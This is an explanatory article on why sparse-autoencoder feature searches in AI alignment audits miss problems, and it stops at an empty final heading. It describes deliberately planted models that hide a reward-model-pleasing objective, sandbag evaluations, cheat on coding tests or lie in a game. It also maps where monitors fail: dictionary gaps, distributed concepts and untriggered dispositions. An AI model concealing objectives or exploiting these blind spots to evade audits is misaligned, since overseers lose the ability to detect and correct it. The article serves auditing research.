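# False negatives in automated AI safety audits that search a fixed set of model features

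## How a feature-based audit works and what counts as a false negative

An alignment audit is a systematic search for harmful or unintended tendencies in an AI model, such as deceiving users or pursuing a goal that its developer never gave it. Auditors can question the model and read its answers. A feature-based audit also splits the model's internal numbers into a fixed list of learned components, called features, each with a short description in English. A program then checks the features that were active during a set of tests for descriptions that suggest deception, concealment or a hidden aim. One reason to examine a model's internals is that its written output is becoming less informative. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) observes that current safety practice relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, and that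 newer models can increasingly reason without writing any.

A developer who runs such an audit before release may receive a clean report, one that names no concerning behaviour or component. The model may be harmless, or the problem the developer feared may lie somewhere the search did not reach. Anthropic, which audited Claude Opus 4 before release, asked in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), "Did our audit catch everything?" Answering that question has to start with what the search does at each step, because any step can miss the problem.

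### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In a large model this vector has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom has one clear meaning, since it may be high for several unrelated subjects.

Interpretability researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the concepts present and $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are their directions. One of their arguments for this is that a typical layer begins with a linear function, which can pick out a concept stored as a direction in a single step.

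If the directions that represent concepts had to be perpendicular, a model could hold only as many concepts as an activation has dimensions. It can hold far more if the directions only have to be almost perpendicular, because the number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. However, each concept then registers faintly along the directions of others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so if a concept and its neighbour are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives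 1.31 instead of 1. This error is tolerable because the two concepts are rarely present together.

Representing more concepts than a model has dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of their toy result carries over to real networks. If something like it does, an auditor cannot read a model's concepts off the individual entries of its activations, and must first learn which directions represent them.

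### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The usual tool for learning them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large list. The list is its dictionary and each entry is a latent; many papers call a latent a "feature". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder gives latent $i$ the strength

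$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, weighted by those strengths, and a constant bias vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

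$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2.$$

The first term penalises poor rebuilding. The second penalises total strength, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, while rebuilding the same vector. The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance.

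*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still gives the same encoder, decoder and loss, but omits the length factor. Other designs obtain sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any strength below it to zero.

Whatever the design, some part of the activation is left over. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the reconstruction error as the activation minus its rebuilt version, $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and the definition rearranges into

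$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}).$$

This identity holds exactly for every activation and every dictionary, but a bad dictionary has a larger $\mathbf{e}$. An auditor who reads only latents reads the sum and ignores $\mathbf{e}$. Engels and colleagues could predict much of $\mathbf{e}$ from the activation itself, so it is not just noise.

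Suppose a model is answering an email about a meeting, and its activation on one token is $\mathbf{x} = (2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.6)$. The dictionary has four latents, each with a direction of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and $b_i = -0.2$ for every latent.

| Label | Direction | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates and scheduling | (1, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
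| polite replies | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| sports results | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| legal text | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.08 | 0 |

With a decoder bias of $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$, the rebuilt activation is $(1.9,\ 0.9,\ 0)$ and the reconstruction error is $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.6)$. The squared error is 0.38. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the sparsity term adds $0.1 \times 2.6 = 0.26$, for a loss of 0.64. The small shortfalls in the first two coordinates illustrate what Templeton and colleagues call shrinkage, where the penalty on strength makes active latents weaker than they should be.

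Suppose the model uses the third coordinate to represent that the user will not check the answer. No latent points in that direction. The "legal text" latent points partly in the opposite direction, but a latent's strength cannot be negative, so the SAE cannot reconstruct the 0.6. An auditor looking at this token sees only "dates and scheduling" and "polite replies". The concept of interest is entirely in the reconstruction error, which holds about 7 per cent of the activation's squared length and would look like an excellent fit in a table of results.

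The loss does not reward relevance to safety. A concept that is rare, or that moves activations only slightly, adds little to the average squared error, so training only weakly favors giving it a latent. Templeton and colleagues say that their objective is only a proxy for what they want.

### How latents get their labels

An SAE produces directions and strengths but no descriptions of what they represent. Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) set out a framework in which language models write a description of each one. The procedure first runs the model under study over a large body of text and records where each latent fires and how strongly. A second language model then reads a sample of the passages where a latent fired and writes a short label for it. In the version that EleutherAI, a non-profit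 research group, describes on its blog, the labelling model also receives the latent's strength on each activating token and a list of the output tokens that the latent makes more likely, so it has some idea of what the latent does as well as when it is active.

EleutherAI scores a label as a classifier, by testing how well the label alone predicts whether the latent fires on a passage. High recall means the label picks out most of the passages on which the latent fires. High precision means the latent fires on most of the passages the label picks out. Precision matters more to someone holding a clean report, although the name suggests otherwise. If a latent is labeled "deception", the concern is that it does not fire on some deceptive passages, and those misses lower precision. Even a good score is reassuring only if the test passages included enough real deception.

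Developers have found it harder to measure a latent's sensitivity (whether it fires when its concept is present) than its specificity (whether the concept is present when it fires). Templeton and colleagues checked specificity by having a language model rate about a thousand activations of each of several latents. Sensitivity was harder to check, partly because it is difficult to generate unbiased text about an abstract concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but no Wikipedia article would serve the same purpose for deception.

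Labels also go wrong in more ordinary ways. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a latent in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model whose label used 89 words to list weekday names and time expressions. The actual pattern was information about time in formal event announcements. A 2026 piece in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, compares two latents that both look like "green". One feeds into later latents for writing web page colour codes, and the other feeds into latents for naming colours across languages. The label "green" would fit both, so an auditor could not tell from it which one could change the model's answer to a question about colour.

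### What the auditing agent does

An auditing agent is a language model that uses a set of tools to question and inspect another model, then reports what it finds. Anthropic's investigator agent had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, it used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that the target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by going back to the target.

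Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *AuditBench*. They built 56 planted models, each deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and asked an agent to find it. The main experiments used versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE tool takes no instructions from the agent. It runs the target on 50 fixed prompts, reads the activations at layer 50, and keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token, along with ready-made labels from Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE. A language model then removes latents that concern syntax or other low-level matters, scores whether the remaining latents at each token share a theme, and discards tokens that score below 0.4. The agent reads what remains, questions the target about anything suggestive, and submits ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

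The filters are needed because the unfiltered output is too long and noisy for an agent to use, but each one can also remove evidence. For example, a filter for shared themes could discard a token on which one odd latent fires among forty-nine ordinary ones, and that latent might be what an auditor wants to see.

Ranking latents by activation strength carries a similar risk. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To reach the answer, Sacramento, the model has to get from Bryant to his team and from there to California. Latents for these steps existed and affected the answer, but the one for the Los Angeles Lakers was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the one for California was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest measured effect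 on the answer. Sorting by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent changes a chosen output, raised that to eight. But attribution needs an output to explain, so an auditor must already know which answer looks suspicious. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it ranks latents over a whole prompt, whereas *AuditBench* ranks them at each token.

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can also search for latents related to it. Templeton and colleagues mostly wrote prompts about the concept they wanted to find, kept the latents that fired on all of them, and removed any that also fired on contrasting prompts. The auditor can also search the text of the labels for words such as "deception" or "secret". In a large model this will probably return something, since the training data are full of lies and betrayals; Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for lying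 and for power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them, so the auditor has to check when the latent fires. A report can be clean even if the dictionary contains a latent labelled "deception", as long as the auditor saw it fire only where deception was the topic of conversation.

### Six conditions for a detection

For an audit to catch a problem through the dictionary, all of the following must hold:

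1. The test inputs bring out the computation.
2. The layer that the auditor reads carries it.
3. The dictionary has a latent for it.
4. That latent fires, and strongly enough to pass the tool's cut-offs.
5. The latent's label leads the auditor to it.
6. The auditor draws the right conclusion.

*AuditBench* includes a successful audit of a model with a planted bias: it expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The SAE tool returned latents about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent asked the model about AI policy. The agent identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone.

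Another planted model in the same collection gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or alter activations helped the agent find this behaviour, probably because of the choice of inputs. Fifty general prompts would not trigger the favouritism unless one of them presented the user as an Anthropic employee, and an SAE can only decompose activations that the model has computed.

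The choice of layer can also cause an audit to miss a concept. Templeton and colleagues read a single layer halfway through Sonnet because they thought abstract concepts were likely to be there. On some prompts they found only latents that tracked the wording of the input or the coming output, and they suspected that the more interesting computation happened in earlier or later layers. They also believe that many concepts are spread over several layers, in which case an SAE on one layer captures only part of each. They thought it quite likely that even their dictionary of 34 million latents was orders of magnitude too small to cover everything Sonnet represents.

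Firing and labelling can fail together, as they partly did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests. The auditing team did not use SAEs during the exercise because training them for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers later applied SAEs to two of the models, they found latents that could count as weak evidence of knowingly making errors. One of these was not among the most active latents, was not generally more active in the underperforming model, and tracked the amount of underperformance only weakly. A refusal latent did become more active specifically on the evaluations, and an auditor who saw it might have read it as a sign of sandbagging. The researchers could not agree on how much SAEs would have helped. They also knew what to look for, which a real auditor would not.

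The final condition concerns judgement, and it can fail even when the evidence is visible. *AuditBench* includes a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE tool surfaced a latent labelled as the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to this behaviour. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code but did not test for the cheating.

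A false negative occurs when an audit reports no problem in a model that has the problem the audit was meant to find. In a feature search, the failure of any one of the six conditions is enough to cause one. If $p_k$ is the probability that condition $k$ holds given that the earlier ones do, the probability of detection through the dictionary is the product $p_1p_2p_3p_4p_5p_6$. For illustration, if each of these probabilities were 0.9, the product would be $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, so the search would miss nearly half of the models with the problem even though no single step was conspicuously weak. An agent that also talks to the model may find the problem in conversation even if the latents did not reveal it.

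### "Not found" and "not present"

The feature search supports only the claim that, on these prompts, at this layer, with this dictionary and these cut-offs, the auditor noticed no latent whose label and firing pattern suggested deception. It doesn't establish the broader claim that the developer introduced earlier would like to make, that the model contains no deceptive computation.

An audit can miss a harmful disposition even when the SAE is perfect. Suppose a model behaves badly only after a trigger that none of the test prompts contains. The disposition is in the model's weights, but the harmful computation never runs during the audit, so the auditor sees no trace of it in the activations. Better prompts might change the audit's result, but a better dictionary would not.

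A model can represent information without having a latent dedicated to it, because several latents together may express what none of them expresses alone. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. An auditor who searched the labels for New York City would find no match and might conclude that the model was not representing it. In principle, a plan to mislead someone could be spread in the same way over latents for the listener's beliefs, a false statement and a desired outcome, none of which would be alarming by itself.

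A clean report reads the same whether the search worked on a harmless model or failed on a harmful one. To tell which happened, the developer needs evidence from outside the report about how often each of the six conditions fails.

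## Concepts the dictionary never learned

An auditor cannot find a concept in the dictionary if the SAE never learned a latent for it. These gaps are partly predictable, because concepts that are rare in the SAE's training text tend to be missing, however much they matter for safety.

### Why training drops rare concepts

Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and each time adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation, in a direction that no latent covers. The SAE then leaves the whole vector in the reconstruction error. This adds $m^2$ to the squared error on each of those tokens, or $pm^2$ on average over all tokens. A new latent that reconstructed the vector perfectly would reduce the average squared error by $pm^2$.

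Suppose a concept moves the activation a distance of $m = 4$, so $m^2 = 16$. If it appears on 1 token in 1,000, learning it reduces the dictionary's average squared reconstruction error by $16 \times 0.001 = 0.016$. Learning a concept of the same size that appears on 1 token in 10 million reduces the error by 0.0000016, one ten-thousandth as much. To match the common concept, the rare one would have to move the activation 100 times as far, with $m = 400$.

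The sparsity penalty reduces the saving further. If the new latent's direction has length 1, the best strength $f$ is the one that minimises $(m-f)^2 + \lambda f$. That is $f = m - \lambda/2$, and the saving falls from $pm^2$ to

$$p\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, 16 becomes 15.6, which hardly matters. But if $m$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best strength is zero, and a latent for the concept does not reduce the loss, no matter how often the concept occurs.

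A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so a rare concept also competes with finer divisions of common ones. Suppose one latent stands for a city that comes up on 1 token in 1,000, and replacing it with two more specific latents would lower the squared error on those tokens by 0.1. The split would lower the average error across all tokens by 0.0001, about 60 times the reduction from learning the rare concept. Templeton and colleagues saw such splits in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of about 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had latents for new subjects, including a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

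### Which concepts had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps by starting from concepts they knew the model had. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a human rater judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. A label about mid-century physicists failed if it only gave Feynman as an example, and barely passed if it singled him out.

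Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But even the largest dictionary, of 34 million latents, covered only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. An auditor searching it by name could not have found latents for about 13 of the 32 boroughs.

The researchers then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements with many mentions almost always had a latent, while those with few or none did not. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency was above a certain threshold, which was similar in all four categories. This threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of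 10 million tokens). The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but because most of them were dead, its threshold was only about 11 times lower. The rare concept in the worked example, which occurs once in 10 million tokens, would have roughly even odds of a latent in the largest dictionary and poor odds in the other two. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues would expect to need on the order of a billion live latents. The count of dead latents is also uncertain, because some may be rare rather than dead. A latent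 that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

The rule is hard to apply directly to an audit. The researchers chose concepts named by a single word because those are easy to count, but no word count gives the frequency of a concept like "the user will not check this answer". The test also didn't show whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAE's training text or the one in Sonnet's. The two texts closely resembled each other, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and the gaps could have come from either.

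Later work supports the link with frequency but gives reason to doubt that a larger dictionary is more complete. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents from image models to annotated concepts, and the quality of the match depends on how frequent a concept is in the data. However, even an untrained SAE's scores rose steadily as its dictionary grew, because a longer list offers more chances of a coincidental match. The study therefore subtracts the untrained score. After that correction, one SAE design peaked at 512 latents, while another generally improved up to 2,048. These dictionaries are much smaller than Sonnet's, so an auditor can learn little from the specific sizes, but the inflated scores are a reason to distrust any raw count of matched concepts.

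An auditor also cannot establish completeness by training a second SAE and finding the same latents. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should aim for dictionaries that come out the same on every training run, examines SAEs that are allowed fewer active latents per token than there are true concepts present. These SAEs recover the concepts poorly, but separate runs can still agree closely. The paper treats high agreement combined with poor reconstruction as a warning sign of a consistent but incomplete dictionary.

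### A model trained to hide its objective

The clearest evidence of how a missing concept affects an audit comes from a model that Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a hidden objective, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second AI, the reward model, scores responses in imitation of human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving good answers.

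The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. Some were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adds that the documents discussed a non-existent University of Oxford paper on the biases of reward models.

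The trained model also exploited the five mistakes that the researchers had held back. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the claim that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of pleasing reward models. By default it readily admitted this, which would have made the audit too easy. They therefore also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

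Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The teams found plenty of oddities and some hints by talking to the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening of a "hidden scratchpad" for it to continue, it sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. But the most important step was finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases, because a team could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it had learned about them.

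The best team found those documents with an SAE after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The researcher prompted the model with "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through latents until finding one that fired most strongly on training passages about reward-model biases. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance, since this was one game with four teams.

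### Agents with and without the documents

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had their investigator agent play it repeatedly. The agent won 13 per cent of the time under what they call realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so they ran many agents in parallel and combined the findings in an outer loop, which raised the win rate to 42 per cent.

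That gain is smaller than it looks. If each run independently had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.87^4$), and at least one of ten would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Pooling many runs therefore did about as well as making four independent runs and always picking the correct finding if there was one. Either agents with the same tools tend to miss for the same reasons, or the outer loop often fails to recognise a correct finding among wrong ones. Both win rates may also be too high, because Bricken and colleagues used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

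The same researchers built two other agents that look for problems in a model's behaviour. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, although a human had to review the many transcripts it flagged. An auditor who also tests behaviour may therefore find a problem even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

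The important experiment for the feature search compared two dictionaries. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the planted model, but failed with an SAE trained on a corpus without the synthetic documents. The planted model had learned about the invented biases in both cases, but only the first SAE had been trained on text about them.

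This bears on the question the Sonnet test left open. A model can represent a concept and act on it even when the SAE's dictionary has no latent for it because the concept was missing from the SAE's training text. Better labels or a more capable agent could not have made up for the missing latent.

A sample report that Anthropic published shows how heavily one of the agents relied on documents. The agent traced the model's behaviour to fabricated training content and proposed analysing more than 630 references to fictional studies more closely. It also overstated the extent of the fabrication, concluding that it covered virtually all areas of human knowledge, when the planted documents concerned one invented paper.

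### The search-engine objection

The winning team may have got these results by searching the dictionary's training documents, without extracting anything the model was hiding. Latents are labelled from the passages on which they fire, so a dictionary trained on incriminating documents also works as an index to them. The team entered a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and got back documents on that subject.

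Anthropic tested this explanation with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and does not look inside the planted model. Semantic search was as effective as the SAE at finding the documents about reward-model biases, at least when the query was the winning team's sentence.

The two methods gave different results for the omelette. If an auditor wants to know why the recipe includes chocolate and searches the training data with the recipe as the query, the search returns other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, latents for reward-model biases fire along with those for cooking. The researchers switched the bias latents on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate. A text search could not have shown this because the recipe doesn't mention reward models.

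The omelette result answers only part of the objection. It shows that an existing latent can reveal something about the model's computation that is absent from the model's output. The comparison by Bricken and colleagues concerns whether the latent exists at all, and the documents seem to have determined that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own SAE, trained on generic text, had latents for individual biases but none for reward-model bias itself. They also worry that a model may arrive at a concept by connecting hints from many documents. No passage would then state the concept directly, and even an SAE trained on the complete corpus might not learn it.

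This matters less when the auditor is the model's developer, who has the training data and can train the SAE on it. The developer can also use the SAE to search that data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes finding "trigger" phrases that the open model Tulu 3 had learned from its training data, and reports that SAE-based search beat ordinary text embeddings at retrieving documents with a given property. But in a real corpus the relevant documents may be so rare that the SAE learns no latent for them, and a habit that emerges during reinforcement learning may have no corresponding documents at all. Anthropic does not expect real cases to come with a small set of data that fully explains the problem. The planted model is probably also an easy case, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were the easiest to audit.

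A dictionary may still give indirect evidence of a secret. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post on an open replication of the planted model, reports a replicable set of latents that differ between responses in which the model conceals its objective and responses in which it confesses. Some differences came from the training, and others were existing linguistic patterns that the training had amplified. But the comparison required examples of confession, which an auditor would have only if they already knew the secret.

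### Checking a dictionary for gaps

An auditor can repeat the borough test with concepts that matter for safety, preferably before looking at the audit's results. The auditor first lists the concepts that the search must be able to find. Broad entries are of little use, because "deception" could pass just because a latent fires on stories about swindlers. Better entries are specific, such as "the user will not check this answer" and "a reward model will score this response".

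For each concept, the auditor writes passages that contain it and others that match them in topic, length and wording but lack it. For the reward-model entry, a pair might be two cookery requests that are identical except that one mentions that a reward model will score the reply. If the negative passages were about sport, a latent for cooking would separate the two groups perfectly. The auditor then runs all the passages through the model and looks for a latent that is consistently stronger on the positive ones.

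In a large dictionary, a search that uses only a few examples can turn up latents that match the concept by chance. If a latent unrelated to the concept ranks 10 positive and 10 negative passages at random, the chance that all the positives rank above all the negatives is 1 in 184,756. Among 12 million live latents, about 65 would do this by chance. With 20 passages of each kind, the expected number drops to about 0.0001. Real latents are inactive on most text, so they would produce fewer chance matches. Even so, the auditor should confirm any candidate on fresh passages, and can run the same search on an untrained SAE of equal size to see how well latents score by chance.

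If no latent separates the passages, the auditor next needs to check whether the model represents the concept at all. Templeton and colleagues could ask Sonnet to list the London boroughs, but a model that conceals something may not answer truthfully. The auditor can instead train a probe, a simple classifier, on the full activations. If the probe separates fresh passages and no single latent does, the model represents the concept but the dictionary has no dedicated latent for it. If the probe also fails, the model may lack the concept at that layer, or the passages may be badly written.

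Researchers disagree about how much such comparisons reveal. In a LessWrong exchange about sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents, one side argued that the method should have performed better if the dictionary were a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts. Marks replied that even a perfect, complete dictionary might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. His argument means that an auditor should not record a gap merely because the best latent fails to outperform the probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, although testing whether a latent for the concept exists remains valid.

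The result is a list showing which concepts have a matching latent and which have none, and the audit report should include the concepts with none. If 12 of 40 concepts have no latent, an auditor who reads individual latents and finds no problem has no evidence about those 12. For the other 28, the auditor still has to measure feature recall, the share of true instances of a concept on which its latent fires.

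The check covers only the concepts someone thought to list. An auditor who had never heard of the planted model might well have left out "known errors of reward models", and a dictionary without a latent for that concept could then have passed the check with no blanks.

### Ways to fill the gaps

A wider dictionary is the only remedy that does not require the auditor to guess what is missing, but training one takes a lot of compute. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If each concept has to appear in the training text some fixed number of times, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the amount of text must grow with the number of latents, so compute grows with the square of that number. Lowering the threshold from 1 token in 12 million to 1 in a billion would take about 83 times as many live latents and nearly 7,000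 times the compute. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every concept in every layer of Sonnet with their method would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and they called for more efficient algorithms.

If the auditor can name a concept, adding text that contains it to the SAE's training data takes far fewer resources than enlarging the dictionary. Suppose the concept occurs on 1 token in 10 million of ordinary web text and on 1 in 1,000 of a targeted collection. If the collection makes up 1 per cent of the training text, the concept's overall frequency rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes a related approach, using specialised SAEs to try to capture rare concepts in a particular domain.

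Chat transcripts and post-training data are natural additions, since they are closer to the conditions under which a chatbot might misbehave. Templeton and colleagues used no chat-format data, yet their latents fired on chat prompts and even on images, so an SAE does not need training on every format in which a concept appears. However, *Decoding Dark Matter* cites a finding by Anders and Bloom (2024) that latents learned from text of one length fail to carry over to longer contexts. To audit an agent that works through long tasks, a developer should include long transcripts of such tasks in the SAE's training data. Transcripts from reinforcement learning are especially valuable because they may contain a habit that no document describes.

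Covering several layers increases the resources needed only in proportion to the number of dictionaries, and the choice of layer mattered for the planted model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the midpoint of the model and found none at later layers. An auditor with a dictionary only for a later layer would probably have missed the concept even if the SAE's training text had included all the synthetic documents.

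## Features that exist but are mislabelled, unlabelled or silent

A feature search can miss a model that deceives even when the dictionary contains a latent for deception. If the latent's label is wrong or too narrow, an auditor who searches the labels will pass over it even when it fires. If it has no usable label, a text search cannot find it. A latent with a reasonable label may also stay off on many true instances of its concept. Better labels can help an auditor find a latent that fires under the wrong name, but they don't help detect the instances on which a latent stays off.

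### Deception latents during a lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at deception latents while a model was lying. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which one player secretly leads the smaller of two teams. Each model received an invented transcript in which it was the secret leader and a candidate for president, and the other players were demanding to know which team it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and nobody enforced the rule against lying. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

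The researchers then ran the game on Google's Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for those models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and checked whether the matching latents fired. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire during most of the lies. Only a latent labelled as secrecy in interactions fired reliably. An auditor who watched only the latents with "deception" in their labels would usually have reported no deception while the model was lying.

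The figure of 38 out of 38 is a poor measure of how often models lie. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and a model that lies 10 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Because the prompt included an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", DeLeeuw and colleagues make no claim about spontaneous lying. These weaknesses matter less for the test of the latents, which requires only some clear lies.

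A bigger problem is that the test didn't include honest answers for comparison. The secrecy latent fired during a game about secret roles, and it might have fired just as reliably if the model had told the truth. The researchers also checked the deception latents on examples from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information. Gemma only read those lies, and a model may represent a false statement differently when writing it than when reading it. The dictionary also had only about 16,000 latents, so it may not have had one for strategic lying.

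### Steering is a different test

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering, which means turning a latent's strength up or down while the model runs. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They picked by hand more than 100 latents with labels about deception, lying, scheming, identity and related subjects. When they turned the deception latents all the way down, the model still falsely claimed to be a snail. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a banana latent.

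The appendix lists a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions. Turning up one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

Latents that fail to steer a model may still detect lying. A latent could fire on every lie without causing any of them, which would make it an excellent detector even though turning it down would not stop the lies. Steering would also fail if the latents were silent, because turning down a latent that is already at zero has no effect. The study cannot show whether this happened, because it checked for firing in Gemma but steered Llama.

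Steering may also fail for technical reasons. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found that the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. Someone judging a clean report should give weight to the inactive latents in Gemma and little to the steering results.

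### Separating responses without labels

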